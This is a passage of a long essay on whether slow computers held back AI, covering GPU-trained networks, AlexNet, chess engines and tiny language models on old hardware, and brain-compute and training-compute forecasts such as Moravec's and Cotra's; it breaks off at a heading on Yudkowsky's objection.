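A graphics chip, or GPU, has hundreds of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that until 2007 a programmer had to rewrite any calculation unrelated to pictures as a series of drawing operations. A few groups had run neural networks this way by 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its graphics chips, which made the work much easier.

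Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much time a graphics card could save. They worked with deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples by a procedure that Hinton and colleagues had published in 2006. They fed small patches of natural photographs to single layers of different sizes and compared a graphics card that had 240 cores with the two-core processor in the same computer. These are the times for a million examples:

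| Parameters in the layer | Two-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The largest layers gained most because large multiplications keep all the cores busy. Raina and colleagues found that four recent deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. Based on the times in the table, these were about the largest networks that an ordinary processor could train on a million examples in an hour. A four-layer network with about 100 million parameters would have taken several weeks to train on an ordinary processor, and the card cut this to around a day.

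Other programs sped up less. Networks whose units each took input from only one patch of the image ran about ten times faster. The new chips needed a good deal of new programming before anybody benefited from them. Sparse coding, a learning method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, ran 5 to 15 times faster, but only after Raina and colleagues devised a version that could do many steps at once. They also had to avoid moving data on and off the card. When they multiplied two tables of a million numbers each, the arithmetic took 0.5 per cent of the time and the transfers took the rest, so they kept all the parameters in the card's own memory.

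Raina and colleagues measured training speed, not accuracy. Their results show that slow processors had kept networks small. They argued that larger networks might do much better but did not test this.

Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, did test it, with a much older method. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Neural networks were among the first programs researchers tried on MNIST in the 1990s, but more complicated methods had since overtaken them. Most researchers thought that plain networks with many layers were very hard to train, because the error signal shrinks exponentially as backpropagation carries it through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks really failed or only needed more training time.

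They trained five plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. These had two to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and between 1.3 and 12 million parameters. They trained them with ordinary backpropagation, which they called "ancient", and used units with an S-shaped response that others had described in 1998. The graphics card ran this training 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. Before each pass through the training set, the program also rotated, stretched and wobbled every digit slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. Other researchers had introduced the wobbling in 2003.

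The best network, with five hidden layers, got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong (0.35 per cent). Training it took 114.5 hours on a graphics card and would have taken about six months without one. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the processors of the 1990s had no more than a twentieth of the speed of those of 2010. At that speed, the same training would have taken around ten years. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected the most successful future methods to combine both.

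The improvement on earlier records could easily be luck. More complicated networks had reached error rates of 0.39 and 0.40 per cent some years before, a difference of only four or five digits in 10,000. The better comparison is with a plain network of one hidden layer from 2003. Adding layers, units and computing time to that basic method had halved the error rate.

Researchers set the older record of 0.40 per cent in 2003, without a graphics card, by using a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small detector to every part of the image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a plain one. On handwritten digits, then, design and computing could substitute for each other, since a plain network with much more computing reached nearly the same accuracy as the convolutional one.

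Cireşan's group went further in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011). They combined several networks, each trained on digits of a slightly different shape or slant, and beat every method published until then. But digits are small and simple, so showing that computing power had held back machine vision in general would require tests on ordinary photographs.

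### AlexNet

Convolutional networks worked on the weak computers of earlier decades partly because they processed small windows of an image. A network that sees a window of 100 pixels has far fewer connections than one that sees millions, according to a Communications of the ACM article about Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s. LeCun said that deep versions worked very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, and that researchers had only recently got both.

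The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, now usually called AlexNet, had both a large set of training data and enough computing power to use it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. Programs in the contest could make five guesses for each photograph, and the winning entry missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

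Much of AlexNet, including backpropagation, gradient descent and convolution, dated from the 1980s or before. Its two best-known new parts were rectified units and dropout.

A rectified unit turns a negative sum into zero. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped units, whose output barely changes once the input is large, so the training program gets almost no signal about which way to move the weights. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that convolutional networks with rectified units trained several times faster, and said they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind. By that estimate, a run of less than a week would have taken several weeks with the older units, so switching to rectified units saved as much time as a chip several times faster would have.

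Dropout, by contrast, was meant to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training photographs instead of learning what they have in common. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, overfitted badly without it. The training program switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time it shows the network an example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. This roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the researchers used extra computing power to make up for a shortage of photographs. They also cropped and mirrored the photographs to produce 2,048 versions of each, and said that otherwise they would have had to use a much smaller network.

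The paper reports the effects of both more hardware and a better idea on the same system, and both kinds of improvement seem to have helped. Using two graphics cards, with twice as many detectors in each convolutional layer, lowered the five-guess error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network. A small change that made neighbouring detectors compete with one another also lowered it by 1.2 points. The researchers wrote that memory and training time mainly limited the network's size, and that all their experiments suggested they could do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

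AlexNet did not run on the largest machine in AI. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes two ways of getting more computing power: connecting many computers in a cluster, or using graphics chips. Google's 16,000 cores were in a cluster, while AlexNet ran on two graphics cards. Raina and colleagues' card had done the work of at most about 130 processor cores, so even with newer cards AlexNet probably had only a small fraction of the cluster's power. The two projects had different goals, and nobody can rank them by a single score. Still, a university group with two cards beat every other entry in its contest by a wide margin. Moravec's model can't explain that result, because it counts only how much computing each researcher has and not how well they use it.

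### Hinton's list

Hinton worked on backpropagation in the 1980s and was still working on it when it finally succeeded. In a set of slides, Hinton (2015), in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, said that researchers had "all drew the wrong conclusions" about why it had failed in 1986. He gave four reasons:

- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
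- Researchers set the starting values of the weights in a stupid way.
- They used the wrong kind of response in each unit, meaning the S-shaped curve instead of the rectified one.

His earlier lecture slides with Srivastava and others give smaller numbers, with computers thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. They also list networks that were too small and starting values that were not sensible. The two lists may be more consistent than they look, because the earlier one is about the 1990s and the later one is about 1986. By Moravec's figures, computers for AI became about 500 times faster between 1990 and 1998, which covers most of the gap between millions and thousands. But these are round numbers from lecture slides, not experimental results, and his life's work had just been vindicated when he gave them.

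Only one of the four reasons is about hardware, and two of the others are very simple ideas. Researchers could have written down the rectified unit in 1986, and it needs less arithmetic than the S-shaped curve. They may have missed such improvements because trying them on a large network took too long, which would fit Moravec's 1976 argument that faster machines help people find better methods. Or perhaps nobody thought of trying them. Hinton does not say which in his list.

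The history of pre-training supports Moravec more directly, because researchers mistook a lack of computing power for a lack of ideas. In 2006 Hinton and others began to train networks layer by layer on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation, and this seemed to be what made deep networks trainable. Raina and colleagues chose deep belief networks for that reason. By 2015 Hinton thought that backpropagation could work without pre-training, although pre-training helps a great deal when labelled data are scarce. Cireşan and colleagues had already trained networks without it.

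Faster computers alone would not have made up for the shortage of labelled photographs. Until shortly before AlexNet, the usual collections of labelled images held only tens of thousands of pictures. With a computer a million times faster in 1986, Hinton could have trained a much larger network, but on photographs it would soon have memorised the few labelled examples available. For handwritten digits he could have produced more examples by distorting the old ones, as Cireşan and colleagues did, but distorting a photograph of one object cannot produce a photograph of a different kind of object.

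### Whether compute was binding

The case that slow computers held AI back is strongest for neural networks in the years just before 2012. A graphics card made for games cost a few hundred dollars and trained a network dozens of times faster than an ordinary processor. Few researchers could have achieved as much by spending that money on extra working time. The price excludes the labour of writing programs for the card, though. Cireşan's group and Krizhevsky's both had to write their own, and Krizhevsky's group made its code public so that others would not have to repeat the work.

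Photograph recognition lacked data as well as compute, since the 2012 result also needed more than a million labelled images. Before anybody had collected them, spending on labelling might have helped the field more than spending on chips. The case that slow computers held AI back is stronger for handwritten digits, because good data had existed since the 1990s, although clever design had come close to the same accuracy without the extra compute.

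The case for 1960 to 1990 is weaker and covers only part of AI. Vision researchers could describe methods that worked slowly and would obviously have been useful if they had run faster. Moravec had much less evidence about reasoning and language. Hanson reminded him that many researchers in those areas believed their programs needed more knowledge. Few researchers tried to buy more speed as the price of 1 MIPS fell from millions of dollars to a thousand, which is also a problem for his argument. Either they misjudged what was holding them back, as he believed, or faster machines would have done little for their programs.

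Researchers' opinions also mattered. A few years after AlexNet, Krizhevsky and his colleagues recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field expected progress to come from careful design by hand. The researchers who first got large gains from graphics cards had kept working on neural networks while that view prevailed, and they got those gains within about five years of the cards becoming easy to program. If they had given up on neural networks in the 1990s, as most of their colleagues did, the gains might have come much later.

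## Whether older computers could have run today's methods

Running a modern program on an old computer can show whether a task needed faster computers. Chess suits this test unusually well because players have long measured their strength with a single number, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the available points in their games. Kasparov's rating was about 2850.

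### Chess on a 1994 desktop

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 largely through speed. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about a thousand for anything else. If championship chess had required 3 million MIPS, home computers could not have played at that level until about 2012, even if their speed had doubled every year.

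Kurzweil (2007) answered the old charge that software lagged behind hardware with the example of Deep Fritz, a commercial chess program running on a few PCs. By his account, it matched Deep Blue with one per cent of the hardware. He said it examined four million positions a second, the same as Deep Thought, a 1988 chess supercomputer, but had a rating 400 points higher. Kurzweil credited better pattern recognition. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end, and it wastes less effort if it judges well which lines to abandon.

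His one per cent is roughly right. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists 4.45 million positions a second for a home PC running the Fritz benchmark, about two per cent of Deep Blue's speed. But the same list gives only 720,000 positions a second for 1988, so part of Deep Fritz's 400-point lead may have come from speed.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a contributor to the web forum LessWrong who writes as hippke, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level if it ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not use a neural network. In the experiment, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine and played 10,000 matches between the full-speed version, slowed-down copies and older programs, then used old benchmarks to convert each limit into MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Stockfish had a rating of about 3400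 on a 2019 computer and fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, sold for desktop computers in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS.

This is about 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The comparison overstates the improvement in software, because Deep Blue's designers relied on speed and used fairly simple algorithms. hippke estimated that modern software needs at most 100 to 1,000 times less computing power than the best PC programs of the period, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Later graphs from the same work suggest that a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power.

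Nobody played these games on a real 486. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke said that the test had used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine, though later work suggested that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Some of the published figures also conflict. According to one statement, Stockfish's rating drops below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS, but another implies that it could stay at 3000 on a computer half as fast as a 200 MHz Pentium, which would be a few hundred MIPS at most.

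The comparison with humans is also uncertain. AI Impacts points out that winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue should be rated above Kasparov. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the best computer rating passed the best human rating only in 2006. But an error of 200 rating points would probably move hippke's date by only two or three years, since each doubling of speed adds roughly 100 points around Kasparov's level.

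### Programs adapted to modern machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that such comparisons mixed up software that is simply better with software that is better suited to fast machines. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for running an old and a new chess program on both old and new hardware. Comparing the programs on the old machine would show how much programmers had improved at the problem their predecessors faced, while comparing them on the new machine would show that improvement plus the benefit of designing for greater speed.

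Stockfish was designed for fast computers, so hippke's result may understate how well a 486 could play chess with today's methods. Programmers who spent years writing for the 486 today might get stronger play from it. Christiano wanted the test to use whichever modern program works best on very small computers.

The reverse test, in hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, was harder to carry out. Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005, lost all 1,000 games to a recent Stockfish on a modern computer, so the result didn't show how far behind it was. Comparing two versions of Stockfish worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. From this, hippke attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement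 to algorithms, although the games were all very short.

Other researchers give hardware a larger share of the credit. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022) attributed between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. This estimate concerns how progress actually happened, so it is compatible with hippke's finding that a much better chess program would have run on a 1994 desktop.

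Christiano's other concern does count against the 1994 date. Programmers use large computers to produce some of the knowledge in a chess program, such as tables of solved endgames and rules learned from huge numbers of games. He wanted to exclude anything that took more computing power than the old program's developers could have used. Endgame tables matter little, since even a 140-terabyte collection adds only about 50 points, by hippke's estimate. Testing is harder to exclude, because Stockfish's developers play new versions against old ones to see whether a change helps. At four hours for a tournament game, 10,000 games would have taken a single 486 more than four and a half years.

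Neural networks depend more on newer hardware. A commenter on Christiano's post described KataGo, a Go program that can play at the level of a strong amateur on one processor core while examining a single continuation for each move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. But the commenter thought it implausible to train such a network on twenty-year-old hardware, so an old computer might have been able to run KataGo's finished network but not train it.

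### The 1989 digit reader, rerun in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, rebuilt a neural network from 1989 and tried modern methods on it. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the original to read handwritten digits from postcodes, an early practical use of backpropagation. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

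He then added newer methods one after another, keeping the size of the network and the set of images the same:

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues' result, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's rerun with the old methods | 82 |
| A newer way of measuring error during training | 87 |
| Adam, a newer form of gradient descent | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
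| Dropout and rectified units | 32 |

The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from the larger MNIST collection. He also had to guess some details of the network. The fall from 102 mistakes to 82 is therefore not evidence of progress. The fair comparison is between 82 mistakes and 32, or error rates of 4.09 and 1.59 per cent.

LeCun's group could have run all these methods in 1989. The improved version needed almost four times as much training, so their Sun workstation would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. The trained network would have read each digit just as quickly. For this task and this network, the researchers lacked methods that their computer was already fast enough to run.

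However, Karpathy had little success with several other modern techniques, including a tiny transformer for images, which did worse than the old convolutional design. He noted that many later inventions matter only in much larger networks. Rectified units alone made little difference in his experiment, although they had made AlexNet's training several times faster.

More data helped. With 50,000 training images, the old methods made 54 mistakes and the new ones made 24. But the run with the old methods showed the network about thirty times as many examples as LeCun's group had used, which would have taken the Sun workstation around three months. Karpathy expected further improvement to require a larger network and a faster computer. Cireşan's group did get much lower error rates on full-size MNIST digits, using networks with more than a million parameters.

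### Language models on 1990s computers

A 1990s computer can run a transformer, as long as the model is very small. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes an experiment on a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory, bought on eBay for £118.88. Yeo (2025), a programmer who collects old computers, adapted the same software to DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows on most PCs. Both used small models that Karpathy had trained to write simple children's stories. These are their speeds in tokens per second:

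| Computer | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 2.08 | not run |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II | 39.31 | 1.03 |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 80.04 | 2.35 |

At these speeds the 1996 laptop would take about four minutes to write 100 tokens with the larger model, which is slow but usable. EXO Labs also estimated that the Pentium II would run a model with a billion parameters, still small by current standards, at 0.0093 tokens a second. At that speed, 100 tokens would take about three hours.

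A story generator does much less than a chatbot that can answer questions about anything. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) observes that very small models can be coherent when their task is narrow enough, but they become much less useful as they shrink further. A 25,000-parameter transformer for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, produces broken sentences. One commenter in *Soul Player C64*, a discussion of the model posted by adunk, suspected that a program that only counts which words tend to follow others would predict text better.

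Better design can make small models more capable. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (2025) presents a chat model with 35 million parameters that performs about as well on instruction-following tests as the smallest GPT-2, which has 120 million. A model of around that size would run on PCs from the early 2000s. SupraLabs, which makes small language models, reports that a user ran its 50-million-parameter model on an old Athlon processor at about 1.3 tokens a second. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so matching it with a third of the parameters does not show that a 1990s PC could have run anything close to a modern chatbot.

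Small models can do more when trained for a single task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can rival leading general models at relation extraction, or finding how the people and things mentioned in a text are connected. The small models were trained for this task, while the large ones were given no examples of it. But even with its parameters compressed, a 360-million-parameter model needs about 0.6 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times what EXO Labs' Pentium II had. Judging by its speed with the 15-million-parameter model, that computer would have taken over twenty seconds per token even with enough memory.

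### Training on the old machine

Some hobbyists have both trained and run transformers on old computers. dbrll wrote *ATTN/11*, a one-layer transformer for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer, to find out whether such a machine could train it within a few hours. Training took about five minutes, according to Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026). The program fits in 32 kilobytes and replaces slow calculations with tables of precomputed answers. After 350 training steps, it could perfectly reverse a list of digits, a task an ordinary program can do in a line or two. hammer32's *MacMind*, a transformer with 1,216 parameters, was trained on a 1989 Macintosh, also for a simple reordering task.

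These projects show that old computers could perform the transformer's basic operations, but not that a researcher in 1975 would have seen any reason to prefer a transformer. On tasks this small, it has no advantage over a conventional program, and its advantages with language appear only in models that those machines could not have trained.

Even the story models would have been hard to train on a 1990s desktop. Training with backpropagation takes about three times as much calculation per token as running the model. The Pentium II could therefore have trained the 15-million-parameter model on about one token every three seconds, and 100 million tokens would have taken around nine years. A supercomputer of the time could have done it much faster, but its owners would still have needed the training text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote that text for the story models, so these tiny programs depended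 on some of the largest computers ever built.

### What survives of McCarthy's claim

The 1-MIPS computers that McCarthy thought good enough for human-level intelligence in 1976 were far slower than a 1994 desktop. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, a 1-MIPS computer could examine about 11,000 chess positions in three minutes. Limited to that number, Houdini, a leading chess program of 2013, has a rating of roughly 2000, which is the level of a strong club player and far below Kasparov. This estimate is rough and ignores the small memories of 1970s computers. It also relies on games between copies of one program, which exaggerate differences in strength, so the true rating might be higher.

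Chess also suggests that better programs compensate less for slow hardware on the slowest machines. Cutting Houdini's search from 4 million positions a move to 2 million lowers its rating by about 80 points, while cutting it from 4,000 to 2,000 lowers it by about 300. In hippke's experiment, too, the advantage of modern software shrank on computers as slow as those of the 1980s. But nobody has proved how little calculation good chess requires, and a better program could need even less than today's.

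McCarthy was right that a computer's failure at a task may be the fault of its program. This undermines Moravec's use of chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. If Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain's power to play, as Moravec supposed, then replacing 3 million MIPS with 68 gives only about 2,000 MIPS for the whole brain, which Moravec would have thought absurd. The hardware that one program needs is a poor guide to how much the task requires.

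McCarthy's larger claim remains unproven. Nobody has written a program for a 1970s or 1990s computer with anything like the general abilities of a person or a current chatbot. Such a program might still be possible, but chess gives little reason to expect one, since the same 44,000-fold saving would have to apply to a far broader set of abilities.

In 1998 Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, to turn training data into efficient programs for the robots to run. On that view, a modest computer might be enough to run an intelligent program, but people would still have to wait for a much faster one to create it.

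## Computing power to run a mind and to train one

Moravec's 100 million MIPS and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second are estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind. Neither man estimated how much calculation it would take to produce the program. In deep learning, the program is produced by training, which has been by far the largest single computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises photographs. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A company may still use more computation in total to serve its millions of users than to train the network.

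The two requirements also have different units. Running a mind requires a certain number of operations per second, because a robot has to recognize objects quickly enough to act on them. Training requires a total number of operations, which even a slow computer can complete given enough time. Comparing a training requirement with a computer's speed therefore requires choosing a deadline, such as a year.

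### When supercomputers passed the brain estimates

TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. In November 2004 IBM's BlueGene/L led the list at 7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, according to Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005). *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005) reports the US government's announcement on 24 March 2005 that the machine had doubled in size and reached 1.35 × 10^14. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 1.37 × 10^14. A computer therefore passed Moravec's 10^14 in the winter of 2004–05. BlueGene/L was still the only machine above that level in November 2005, according to TOP500 (2005), but seven years later a hundred computers exceeded twice Moravec's figure.

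Supercomputers took longer to reach Kurzweil's threshold. Titan, the American machine that led TOP500's *November 2012* (2012), just missed it at 1.76 × 10^16. China's Tianhe-2 passed it with 3.39 × 10^16 in TOP500's *June 2013* (2013). Kurzweil had expected a supercomputer to reach it by 2010. He had cited a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would do 10^15 calculations a second by 2005, about four times what BlueGene/L achieved that year.

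Human-level AI did not appear at either date. In 2013, AlexNet was still the best-known success of deep learning. The absence of human-level AI counts against the simplest version of the sufficient reading, in which the software appears as soon as a powerful enough computer exists.

Moravec had already answered this objection in 1998, when he wrote that the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that their owners would need them for scientific calculations that no cheaper machine could do. He was right on both counts. BlueGene/L simulated nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World’s Most Powerful* (2012) presented Titan as a tool for scientific research. Moravec's forecast depended on the price of that much computing power falling to about $1,000, so the dates when supercomputers reached it do not test the forecast.

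That price condition was doubtful. Grace calculated that a $1,000 artificial brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. Somebody should therefore have built one at that price, a little over a decade before Moravec's date. At the hardware prices Grace gave for 2015, 10^14 FLOP per second cost about $300,000. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100, a chip Nvidia sold for AI work, did about that much for roughly $10,000.

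By 2015 at the latest, AI developers could therefore afford the computing power that Moravec thought was enough to run a mind. Even if he was right, they might still have lacked enough to train one.

### Moravec's factory computers

Moravec distinguished running a mind from training one, and he assigned the training to factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. He noted that a factory could copy what one machine had learned into "myriads of individual robots", whereas every animal has to learn for itself. Kurzweil had a working example in speech recognition. His team spent years correcting one research computer as it processed thousands of hours of recorded speech, and customers could then download the result in seconds.

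The later AI industry works in much the same way, which weakens Moravec's own argument that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to develop one artificial human. If the owner can copy the result without limit, the supercomputer produces far more than one. AI companies have spent on that basis, and by late 2026 they were crowding out scientists. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest in its history, because AI companies were buying up memory and other components.

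Moravec's factory computer would still have been too slow to train the largest models in a year. If a robot's computer does 10^14 operations a second, the factory's does 10^17, or about 3.15 × 10^24 in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Those totals are about 6 and 160 times what the factory computer could do in a year.

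Training the smaller GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The table shows how long each training job would take at full speed on Moravec's imaginary computer and on three real ones. The most recent of these is LineShine, the Chinese machine that ranks first on TOP500's *June 2026* list.

| Computer | Operations per second | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
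|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, June 2005 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 23 years | 4,600 years | 116,000 years |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 5 weeks | 19 years | 470 years |
| Moravec's factory computer | 10^17 | 12 days | 6 years | 160 years |
| LineShine, June 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 13 hours | 15 weeks | 7 years |

These times are rough estimates. Grace's conversion from instructions to FLOP would put the factory computer at about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. It would then fall short by factors of about 45 and 1,100, though the conversion was fitted to much slower machines and may not hold at this scale. TOP500 ranks computers by their speed at arithmetic on long, precise numbers, while developers train AI models with shorter ones, which chips handle faster. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on a test that mixes long and short numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer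 in the world crown*. But training programs rarely use a computer's full speed.

Even so, the table helps to explain why human-level AI did not appear in 2005. If it requires at least as much training computation as GPT-4 received, BlueGene/L was thousands of times too slow to produce it in a year. The thesis can therefore pass the supercomputer test if its threshold is the computing power needed to train a mind.

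Moravec had written about training computers before the test took place, so taking them into account is not a suspicious change of threshold after the fact. But he gave no reason for the factor of 1,000, and he seems to have been thinking of the computers a factory might own rather than how much calculation learning requires. Training Grok 4 in one year would take a computer about 160,000 times as powerful as the robot's.

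Tianhe-2 is harder to reconcile with the view that faster computers were sufficient, because the hardware for a model the size of GPT-3 existed before the software did. In theory, Tianhe-2 could have trained GPT-3 in five weeks in 2013, seven years before OpenAI did, and even at a tenth of its full speed it would have needed less than a year. Nobody tried, and nobody would have known how, because the transformer was not published until 2017.

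### The power needed to run a current model

Moravec's estimate looks better as a figure for running a model. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a computer doing 10^14 FLOP per second could run a model with a trillion parameters at 50 tokens a second, much faster than people read. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs less than a fifth of that computing power to run at the same speed. Companies seldom disclose the size of their best models, and many current designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Running a leading model for one user probably takes computing power within a factor of ten or so of Moravec's figure.

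Running a mind takes memory as well as speed. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs a hundredth of that, which is still too much for a chip like the V100, so companies spread such models over several chips. Carlsmith warned that memory and the speed of moving data, rather than FLOP, often limit AI programs.

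The match is also partly luck. Language models do not work as Moravec imagined, by imitating the brain's clusters of neurons, and they do not control a body or learn continuously from experience as a person does. Still, his 10^14 was a fairly good guide to the hardware needed to run a capable AI program, though far too low for the hardware needed to train one.

### Carlsmith's range and Cotra's forecast

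Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His main method was to count the signals passing between neurons. The brain's synapses receive somewhere between 10^13 and 10^15 of these a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

He gave less weight to estimates that scale up from one part of the brain, as Moravec's does, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Another method set an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, and the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most that many FLOP a second.

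Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 was needed. He said that such software might be very hard to create. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that copying the brain's biology would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second, depending on how much biological detail the copy includes.

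Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his range as an input to a forecast of the computing power needed for training. Carlsmith himself did not try to date human-level AI from it. As he explained, training turns compute and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make", so an estimate of the training required also partly measures how hard the software is to make. Moravec and Kurzweil had needed separate arguments about the software.

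Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, went roughly as follows:

- Estimate how much compute a model as capable as a brain would use each second.
- Estimate how much experience it would need in training. This depends on the length of the tasks it must learn, since a task that takes a month gives far fewer lessons per unit of compute than one that takes a second.
- Project how fast the compute available for training will grow, from trends in spending and chip prices, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
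- Find the year when the available compute reaches the requirement.

She repeated this for several possible requirements and averaged the results. One of the lowest was the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest was the amount that all animal nervous systems did during evolution.

Arithmetic shows why she did not rely on the lowest estimate. A brain running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second does about 10^23 operations in thirty years, about as many as GPT-3's training took. At Kurzweil's rate it does about 2 × 10^25, about as many as GPT-4's training took. Neither model had the range of abilities of a thirty-year-old. A child's brain starts with a structure that evolution produced, and the calculation leaves out the computation needed to produce it.

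Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, allowed for AI speeding up its own development and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. With the new figures, Davidson's model gave 2030.

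The size of the change is easy to reproduce. Alexander describes the gap to human-level AI as about twelve factors of ten, which growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover in about 22 years and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption about algorithms. She had assumed that they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. She had said she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model. The growth in hardware was much closer to her forecast. This does not confirm her estimate of the computing power required, because 2030 is still a forecast.

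### Yudkowsky's objection

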